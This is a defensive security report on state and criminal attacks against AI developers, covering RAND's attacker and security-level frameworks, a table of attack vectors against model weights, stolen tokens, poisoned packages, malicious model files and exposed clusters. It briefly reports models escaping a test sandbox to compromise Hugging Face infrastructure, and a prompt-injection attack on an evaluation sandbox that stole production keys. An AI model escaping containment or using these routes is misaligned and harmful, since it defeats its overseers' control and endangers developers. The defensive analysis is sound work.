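# State-backed and other advanced attackers inside AI infrastructure: espionage, model theft, tampering with training, and how to defend against them

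## The attackers, their three aims and what an AI developer holds

A company that builds large AI models keeps most of what it owns in computer systems. It trains each model on a cluster of specialised processors, saves the result as a set of files, and runs the model on other machines to answer customers' requests. The most important files contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The most valuable targets are frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day.

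Criminals attack AI developers for money. A smaller number of attackers work for states, with budgets and patience that ordinary corporate security is not designed to handle. Once inside, they can read internal information, copy the model, or tamper with its training.

### Advanced persistent threats and how they work

Security specialists call a skilled, well-funded group that enters a chosen target and stays there unnoticed for a long time an advanced persistent threat (APT). Most such groups have state backing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a standard definition in its glossary entry *advanced persistent threats*. Under this definition, an APT has the expertise and resources to attack a target in several ways, including cyber, physical and deceptive means. It seeks a foothold from which it can take information out, undermine the organisation's work,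 or wait to do either later. It pursues its objectives over a long period, adapts as defenders resist, and maintains whatever contact with the system it needs.

An intruder may wait in a training cluster for a year without taking anything, so a defender who finds nothing missing has little evidence that no one is there.

Analysts divide a long intrusion into stages, though they differ slightly on where each begins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists stages including reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's systems) in its overview *The AI Security Landscape*. A simpler division has five stages: entry, foothold, wider access, collection and exit.

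Attackers often get in by ordinary means. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing emails to reach trade secrets at Google and other large US companies. It also cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had released a fix more than two years earlier. Many intruders now use no malware. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from the US security company CrowdStrike classes 82% of the company's detections during 2025 as malware-free, because the intruders used valid credentials and trusted connections between services. In system logs, this kind of entry looks like an employee logging in.

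Next, the intruder sets up a way to return if they lose their original access. This could be a second account or a program that restarts with the machine.

The first machine an intruder enters rarely holds anything of value, so the intruder moves on to others and gathers permissions along the way. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that criminal groups take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, an interval called "breakout time". The fastest case took 27 seconds. A state group that wants to stay for years has less reason to hurry.

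Collection means finding the target and gathering it in one place. At an AI developer, the intruder will look for a copy of the weights that somebody made for an experiment and forgot. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the routes to theft.

The three aims differ in how much an attacker has to take out of the developer's systems. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes their removal comparatively easy to notice. Someone can pass on a research idea in a short conversation, and an intruder who came to alter something need not take anything out. Watching only outgoing traffic therefore protects a developer against copying, but only partly against observing and hardly at all against tampering.

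### Observing, copying and altering

Observing means reading data stored in the systems or passing through them, such as research plans, source code or customers' questions. It benefits the attacker for as long as it continues. Copying means taking a complete asset to use elsewhere, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Altering means changing data, code, weights or settings so that the system does something its owner did not intend.

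Security engineers sort such harms by the property that the attacker breaks. Confidentiality holds when only authorised people can read or take information. Integrity holds when data and systems remain as their owner made them. Observing and copying break confidentiality; altering breaks integrity. (A further property, availability, concerns whether a system works when people need it. An attacker who merely shuts a data centre down breaks that one.)

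The distinction matters in practice because the best-known standard, RAND's 2024 report, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and leaves the poisoning of training data out of its list of attacks. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, its lead author confirms that the work is concerned with the confidentiality of the weights. Some of RAND's measures also help against tampering, such as regularly comparing machines with a known clean configuration. But a developer can earn a high RAND level for its weights without showing that nobody can interfere with its training. A later RAND design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, covers both confidentiality and integrity for facilities that run finished models.

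One intrusion can serve more than one aim. The hackers who breached Google had enough access to read source code, and they could also have changed it. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* article whose headline reported that they had the ability to alter the code.

According to RAND, attackers want a model's weights because the weights condense nearly everything expensive about it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These prices are now old, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Besides the weights, RAND reckons, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure fixed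 before training), which the weights may reveal.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the greatest danger to US interests is the theft of models a company still keeps for internal use, because these are more advanced than what the public can buy. A developer that gives its released product the best protection may therefore have ranked its assets in the wrong order.

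Attackers can also target algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model as distinct from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these insights. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year, which the paper rounds to threefold. A rival who learns a year's worth of such techniques could in principle get nearly three times as much out of the same machines. The best protection for weights is to keep them on a few guarded servers, but this is hard to do with insights because they are spread across documents, chat messages and people's heads.

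The gains from each aim differ a good deal between the things a developer holds:

| Asset | Observing | Copying | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Learn what the developer collects, buys and filters out | Save the cost of collecting and cleaning it | Plant examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend |
| Training and serving code | Learn methods, and find flaws to exploit later | Rebuild the developer's tools elsewhere | Change how every later model trains or runs |
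| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and finished weights | Infer the architecture and some of the techniques | Run the model without restrictions or monitoring | Swap or edit a model before release |
| Serving machines | Watch requests and answers as they pass | Take the weights from a machine that has to load them | Change the answers that chosen users receive |
| Customer conversations | Learn customers' plans, code and personal affairs | Build an archive for intelligence work, or to train another model | Falsify the record of what a user asked or a model answered |
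| Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) | Map who can reach which system | Log in as an employee or a service | Add accounts or widen permissions, for a lasting foothold |
| Research notes and messages | Learn which ideas worked and which failed | Hand a rival the full record | Mislead the developer's own researchers with false results |

Credentials are worth little in themselves and open every other row.

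### RAND's five classes of attacker

"State-backed" is too coarse a label to plan a defence around, since the same intelligence service may spend a week on one target and five years on another. RAND therefore classifies operations and leaves the identity of the attacker aside. After interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged in 2026. Each class covers operations roughly comparable to, or weaker than, the following:

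| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
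| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
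| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access, developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes mark thresholds on a continuum, and attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. APTs, as NIST defines them, fall mostly into OC4 and OC5.

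The budgets in the upper rows understate the attackers' resources. Ten million dollars spread across 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, not much more than wages. That is enough because the state has already paid for the tools, including stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. RAND warns against the common habit of estimating security by the price of an attack, because a group that reuses its tools pays only the marginal cost.

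OC4 and OC5 operations differ in frequency as much as in budget. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That is believable, since its report also cites a *Washington Post* account of leaked documents showing that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An AI developer should expect to face OC4 operations routinely, while its exposure to OC5 depends on how badly some government wants what the developer has.

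RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation is to succeed at each kind of attack, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a state mounts n independent operations, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With illustrative values of 5% for p and 20 for n, that chance is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from every attempt and defenders learn from those they catch.

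RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3, even though an insider such as a disgruntled researcher has no attack infrastructure and no team. It does so because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part.

### The five security levels

Each class of attacker has a security level with the same number, from SL1 to SL5, defined by the operations that a system at that level should stop. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures its experts thought necessary. The levels are cumulative. The measures below are a small selection.

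| Level | What the system should withstand | Some of the measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Login with more than one proof of identity, access control for sensitive assets, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
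| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Central storage of weights, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on output rate built into hardware, confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator), four independent layers |
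| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, mathematical verification of key hardware, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system could only plausibly be claimed to thwart most of the operations it faces. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and doubted that standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays an unverified *Financial Times* report that places the frontier laboratories at or just below SL3. Defending against routine state operations calls for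 SL4.

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed widely on those for SL4 and SL5, the two levels that matter most against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The disagreement reflects how little anyone can test, so a developer should treat the upper levels as informed judgement about what ought to work.

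Know-how needs its own security rating, because a single rating for the whole company would hide any difference between the protection of its know-how and of its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define parallel levels for algorithmic insights and note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

### What the public record contains

CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. It names five of these groups. One, which CrowdStrike calls MURKY PANDA, tried common passwords against accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations in several industries. Another, WARP PANDA, repeatedly broke into North American technology firms and kept its access.

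CrowdStrike sells security services, and the 58% is a share of the cases that it saw and attributed itself. Its customers are not a random sample. The sector is also broad. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, it includes computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, so the 58% could include intrusions at IT consultancies that had nothing to do with model weights. CrowdStrike does not say in its public summaries how many of the intrusions involved an AI developer.

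The company also attributes 47% of state-sponsored hands-on intrusions in the sector to a North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. The 58% and 47% figures cannot be shares of the same count because they add up to more than 100%. The group gets its people hired for remote technical jobs under false identities, mainly for the salaries, but the jobs also give them valid logins.

CrowdStrike's claim about AI became stronger as it was repeated. Its analysts wrote that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China. The headline of its press release was "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". Two days later, The Washington Times (2026) reported as fact that the five groups were stealing valuable AI technology. The published numbers support the analysts' statement. They show that state groups often break into technology companies, which is reason enough for an AI developer to prepare,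 but they document no stolen model.

Few events involving AI assets are confirmed, as opposed to alleged or demonstrated in a laboratory, and none of the clear cases is a state operation. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in at an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 is a less certain case. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder appeared to be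 an individual without government ties and that OpenAI had not yet confirmed the details.

Accusations are more common. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, alleged that organisations abroad, most of them Chinese, were distilling American models on a vast scale, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. China rejected the charge, as eWeek notes. Just Security, a law and policy journal, records similar complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic about Chinese AI companies. Even if all these accusations are true, they don't imply that anyone broke into a data centre, because distillers can collect a model's outputs by asking it questions.

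In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model or system that they control. Much of the knowledge about poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input is present) comes from these demonstrations. A good demonstration shows that an attack can work under stated conditions, but not how often anyone tries it outside the laboratory. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was highly uncertain.

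Two brief web searches and one brief news search found no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. None of the searches specifically covered the poisoning of a frontier training run, so confirmed cases of that may exist.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. RAND observes that most APTs go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A stolen model might also never appear in public. Staff of the security firm Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one laboratory was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared. The newspaper got the story third hand, and the official may have had better reasons than the one repeated.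 But the reasoning as reported is poor, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model could run it in private, and publishing it would show the victim where to look.

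## Closing the technical routes into machine-learning platforms

Because so few cases are public, defenders have to plan around estimates of what attackers can do. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors (techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights) in nine categories. A technique made the list if RAND found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used out of public view.

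### RAND's 38 attack vectors

The experts scored each technique for each of the five attacker classes. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The estimates assume the victim is an average technology company at roughly SL1. Success means real progress towards obtaining the weights, even if the attacker is still far from having them.

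| Category | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaw, fix available but not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Reported flaw without a complete fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Ready access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
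| | Guessing and cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | Backdoors built into algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Flaws in the system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secret material that breaks a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
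| Bypassing the security system | Wrong configuration or policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Alternative, less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AI-specific | Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Deliberate compromise of machine-learning components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Prompts that make a system run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
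| | Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Side channels, such as stray electromagnetic signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
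| | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Defeating tamper protection in hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Seizure by a military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
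| | Code and infrastructure built into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing staff or winning their help | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Access that the organisation approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

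Ten techniques score above 1 even for amateurs. Routine state operations (OC4) reach the top score on nine. Three of those nine involve credentials, three involve outside software, components or services, two exploit software flaws, and one uses a less secure copy of the data. OC4 groups score only 2 on side channels. A state group therefore rarely needs unusual methods against a company with ordinary security.

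RAND used the scores to place each defence in its benchmarks, at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the technique it counters. Protection of exposed credentials therefore belongs in SL1, and protection against compromised machine-learning components in SL2. Nine techniques score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these nine.

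Closing most of the routes into a platform can still leave an attacker likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has nine independent routes, each with an 80% chance of working. The chance that all nine fail is 0.2^9, or about one in two million. If the company closes eight of them completely, the attacker still has an 80% chance of succeeding through the ninth. Real routes are not independent, but RAND also concludes that extra investment in one category does not make up for gaps in another.

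An intruder who gets in through a poisoned package, a malicious model file or an open cluster usually still needs credentials that work on other machines. Limiting what each credential can do therefore helps defend against all three.

The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the techniques as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five in the AI-specific group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that used the company's Claude models, suggests that the scores for weaker attackers are already too low. It describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, at least two of whose members were undergraduates. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. RAND's experts had given a lone professional a 20–40% chance of finding and using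 one. Anthropic picked its most notable cases and couldn't see operations that used other companies' models, so the report can't show how common such groups are. Defenders should still treat the OC1 and OC2 scores as minimums.

The four routes below are technical routes into the machines used to train and run models. Threats involving insiders and vendors' staff need separate defences.

### Stolen credentials

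An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it generally works for whoever holds it. Developers put tokens into code, configuration files and applications so that programs can use each other's services, and some of these tokens end up in public. An attacker who finds one can log in without exploiting a software flaw.

In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals used a single token stolen from a developer to gain administrator access to the victim's entire cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic suspects affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. Anthropic does not name the victim or identify it as an AI developer, but AI developers use the same kinds of token and cloud account. A security team that reviews its logs once a day would have seen the intrusion only after it was over.

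The affiliates found credentials in bulk. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and automatically searched them for secrets that developers had left inside. Attackers can get a company's key this way without targeting that company.

Once inside, the intruders used one working credential to collect others. They copied stores of secrets, obtained more powerful tokens and got into the systems that build and release software. They also created new credentials, which kept working after the victim replaced the stolen ones. A victim therefore has to replace the stolen token and also find every account, key and device added while it was valid.

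State groups steal credentials too. Anthropic describes an espionage operation that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. The attackers got in mainly by abusing a legitimate sign-in method in which a user approves a new device by entering a short code on the real login page. If an attacker supplies the code, the victim approves the attacker's device. In part of the campaign, the attackers took mail records from at least eight organisations.

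This method gets around hardware security keys, one of the better defences, which RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for in sensitive interactions. The keys defeat a fake login page because they work only with the genuine site, but here the victim is on the genuine site. A company has to switch this sign-in method off for every account that does not need it, and allow new devices only after a separate check.

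To protect its tokens, a company can search its own published code, apps and software images for secrets before someone else does. It can move keys out of code and into a key management system, which is another SL2 measure. It can also make tokens expire quickly and restrict each one to a single task. The restriction matters more than the expiry time. A one-hour lifetime is shorter than the three-hour takeover, but it would not have prevented the takeover if the token had let its holder create new tokens.

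These measures slow research and make training less reliable. A training run that lasts for weeks has to renew its short-lived token repeatedly, and if the service that issues tokens fails, the run may stop and leave thousands of processors idle. Narrow permissions also make researchers wait for approval when their work changes. Administrators tend to respond to complaints about these delays by granting broad access that is meant to be temporary, so somebody has to review permissions regularly and remove those that nobody uses.

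Keys to AI services deserve the same protection as any other production credential. According to a report by Anthropic, thieves can resell them or use the victim's account to launch attacks that appear to come from the victim. One thief used a stolen key for about three weeks. An alarm on unusual spending would catch careless use, though one hacktivist in the report rotated among many keys and blended in with their owners' normal traffic.

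### Poisoned software packages

A machine-learning program depends on many packages that other people wrote, and each may bring in several more that the developer never chose. Installing a package can run its code immediately, with the permissions of the person or machine that installs it, and machines used for training often hold valuable credentials.

Attackers can get malicious code into this chain by taking over the account of someone who maintains a popular package, or by publishing a package whose name resembles a trusted one. In dependency confusion, an attacker gives a public package the same name as one a company uses internally, and the company's installer fetches the public one by mistake.

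In 2024, RAND's experts scored attacks through outside code at 1 for amateurs, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for both classes of state operation. Experts whom RAND consulted in 2025 for its report on algorithmic insights rated software supply-chain compromise as feasible for every class, including amateurs. They were considering the theft of know-how rather than weights, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. But their reasoning also applies to weights, because it rests on how easily anyone can exploit the open-source software beneath most AI development. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the two least capable classes, OC1 and OC2, since it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

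Anthropic documents a closely related fraud against people who use AI tools. Attackers set up websites that offered discounted access to leading models and got visitors to install a program. Many of these programs posed as well-known tools, including Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, and collected every password and session token on the machine. When victims reset their accounts, the program sent the attackers the new sessions as well. These programs were counterfeits rather than poisoned versions of genuine packages, but in both cases defenders have to wipe the infected machine before changing passwords, or the attackers will get the new ones too.

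The basic defence is to record the exact version of each package and its cryptographic fingerprint, a short value computed from the file's contents. If someone replaces the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installer rejects the replacement. This does not protect against a package that was already malicious when the company first recorded it, so many teams also keep approved packages on an internal server and wait some days before accepting a new release, hoping that someone else will find any problem first.

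That delay leaves a company that holds back every update exposed for longer to known flaws with uninstalled fixes, which score 3 for amateurs and 5 for states. The company can address this by handling security fixes separately and rushing the few that matter. RAND cites nearly 30,000 flaws with a critical severity rating reported over a decade, while a crowdsourced database showed that attackers had exploited at least 186 of the flaws discovered in 2022. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is wide enough to make triage worthwhile.

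A company can also limit what a bad package is able to do. On a build machine that holds no credentials and cannot open connections to the internet, malicious code has little to steal and nowhere obvious to send it. (It could still change how a model trains, which calls for checks on the training process itself.)

RAND's software benchmarks become much stricter at the upper levels. SL1 requires only a review of a program's reputation before use. SL3 adds an inventory of all software. At SL4, machines may run only approved applications, and all software must meet level 3 of SLSA, a standard for showing how and from what source a program was built. SL5 allows software only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Applying the SL5 rule to a whole research laboratory would stop most experiments. At SL3, RAND recommends applying the strictest controls to code that accesses the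 weights and keeping outside code there to a minimum. This is less disruptive because a laboratory may have thousands of programs but only a handful that need to read the weights.

### Model files that run code when loaded

People who wouldn't run a stranger's program often download a stranger's model, even though loading a model can also run code. Saving a model converts objects in memory into a sequence of bytes (serialisation), and loading it reverses the process (deserialisation). In Pickle, a Python format, the file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include calls to other functions. Loading a Pickle file therefore means running a small program written by whoever made the file. Pickle's documentation warns against loading untrusted files, but several common ways of saving models still use Pickle.

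Sharing only a model's weights, as plain numbers, helps, but Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that it moves the problem elsewhere. Someone still has to supply the model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs.

Even model file formats with a reputation for safety can be exploited. In early 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in the machine-learning library Keras. A malicious file in Keras's own format could run any code its author chose when loaded, even with the library's "safe mode" on. The file did not need to contain a hidden program, because the attack misused functions already in Keras. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, added a scanner rule for the flaw, but other scanners on the platform still missed it weeks later.

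Those static scanners inspect a file without running it, looking for patterns that someone has already identified. Digregorio and colleagues instead developed MOAT, which runs the model and monitors what it does to the host computer. They reasoned that ordinary programs differ too much for anyone to list everything they may legitimately do, whereas models in the same framework (the software library that loads and runs them) behave very much alike. A model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local file is suspicious whatever technique produced the connection.

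MOAT treats an action on the host, such as reading a particular file or starting a process, as suspect if it falls outside the set of actions expected of the framework in its current phase, such as loading. The method works well if that set is complete enough to cover benign models and narrow enough that an attacker can do no harm within it.

To build the list of expected actions, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated themselves and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face. They recorded the system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and translated them into actions with context, so that reading the model's own file counts separately from reading the computer's password file. They then checked every proposed entry by hand, assuming an attacker would try to abuse it. The resulting lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries for each combination of framework and phase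 and 27 distinct entries in all. During a test, the tool prepares the framework and then starts recording just before the phase begins, which keeps ordinary start-up activity out of the results.

They finished the lists before testing any attacks. The tests covered 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 334 from an earlier study's collection and 31 demonstration attacks. Twenty-three of the attacks used eight publicly known flaws, four used a flaw that was not yet public and four used a previously published technique. The tool caught every attack and raised no false alarms. PickleBall, an earlier defence for Pickle files, had false-alarm rates above 20%.

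The tool raised no false alarms across a great many models, which is stronger evidence than its detection of all 31 demonstration attacks. Those attacks represent only about ten distinct weaknesses and are not a random sample of possible attacks. Even with a random sample, detecting 31 out of 31 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 9%. None of the attacks was designed to evade this tool, and outsiders have had little chance to try because the researchers planned to release their code only after peer review.

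The tool also has limits. It covers loading and running for PyTorch and Keras models but only running for TensorFlow models, and it does not cover training. It works on Linux computers with one common type of processor, and it assumes that the framework itself is trustworthy. It looks for attacks on the host computer, so it would not catch a model that someone has trained to give harmful answers. It would probably also miss a file that behaved normally during the test and attacked only under some later condition, and a state group can wait a year for that condition. Any method that judges software by running it has this problem.

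Running time is a smaller obstacle. On a laptop, preparation took about 0.1 to 2.3 seconds, and monitoring slowed the program by up to about 3 seconds, with larger files slowed more during loading. This delay is acceptable for checking files on arrival. For continuous monitoring in production, the researchers recommend a different way of tracing system calls, because theirs interrupts the program too often.

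A sensible defence combines the methods. A static scanner removes files with known tricks with little effort. Staff then open the remaining files on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, monitor them, and save the weights in a plain-number format for use elsewhere. Someone also has to review or rewrite the code that defines the architecture. This step takes the most work, possibly days of an engineer's time for an unusual model, so most laboratories will want to reserve it for models that will run near valuable assets.

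### Shared clusters and hosted services

AI processors are expensive, so their owners try to keep them busy by sharing them among teams or customers. Scheduling software accepts jobs and distributes them across the machines in a cluster. Because it is designed to run other people's code, anyone who can reach its control page without logging in can run code across the cluster, even if the software has no flaws. An engineer may have opened the page to the internet for a quick test, or assumed that the office network was enough protection.

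In Anthropic's account, the Chinese-speaking espionage group with the student members entered some networks through weak or stolen credentials and exposed consoles. It then moved between machines by reusing passwords and finding more unprotected management pages. At a retail company, it reached production systems and showed that it could change them. All the victims of its hands-on intrusions were in China, and Anthropic does not mention any AI training cluster among them, but the same methods could work against a machine-learning platform with weak credentials or exposed consoles.

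Customers who share a machine can also be a risk to each other. Cloud providers often separate them with containers, which give each program its own view of the machine while all of them use the same underlying operating system. A flaw in the shared operating system can let one customer reach another's data. Anthropic reports that some criminals open accounts with new, poorly secured providers to break out of their containers. A provider that hosts customers' models is especially exposed if it loads any file they upload, because a malicious model file lets the attacker run a program on the shared machine.

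The most relevant case for AI developers began in a sandbox that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. A Russian-speaking criminal group inserted malicious instructions into material the sandbox processed and obtained the credentials it held, including the vendor's production keys for several AI providers. The group then targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, making small changes to the same method for each. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt to do so failed and its own systems were not breached.

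RAND's nearest category, prompts that make a system run code, scores 3 for a lone professional, higher than any other AI-specific technique. The instructions got in because AI systems cannot reliably separate text they should process from text they should follow as instructions, and no complete fix exists. But the sandbox did not need production keys, and a test key with a small spending limit would have made the intrusion nearly worthless. Other attackers used the same kind of trick against AI services that had installed LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different model providers, and took production keys from those services' cloud containers.

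A breach of a shared service also harms its customers. Anthropic's report describes criminals who broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 customer organisations. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. An AI developer can lose its tokens this way even if its own network is well protected, which is a reason to give each outside service a separate credential with narrow permissions.

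The first remedy for clusters is to keep control pages on a private network and require a login even there, which costs little. Customers' jobs, unreviewed model files and a company's own frontier models should also run on separate physical machines, and RAND's SL3 benchmark includes dedicated devices for weights. This stronger separation is expensive because separate groups of machines cannot share spare capacity. If two teams each need 1,000 processors but never at the same time, they can share one set of 1,000, but they need 2,000 if kept on separate machines. A developer therefore has to decide which assets justify the cost of idle hardware, and finished weights justify it more than most.

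### What to do first

RAND advises companies to bring one security level to maturity before investing in the next, but gives no complete order within a level. Its experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which of them do most of the work. A team with limited time can instead ask how weak an attacker could use a route, how many other routes the fix would obstruct, and how soon it could finish. Those questions suggest roughly this order:

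1. Revoke exposed credentials and reduce what the remaining ones can do. Even amateurs have about an even chance with an exposed credential, the search takes days, and the reduced permissions will slow intruders who arrive by other means.
2. Put control pages behind a login on a private network, and install fixes for known flaws on everything that the internet can reach. Attackers scan for both constantly. A team can run the same check on itself from outside.
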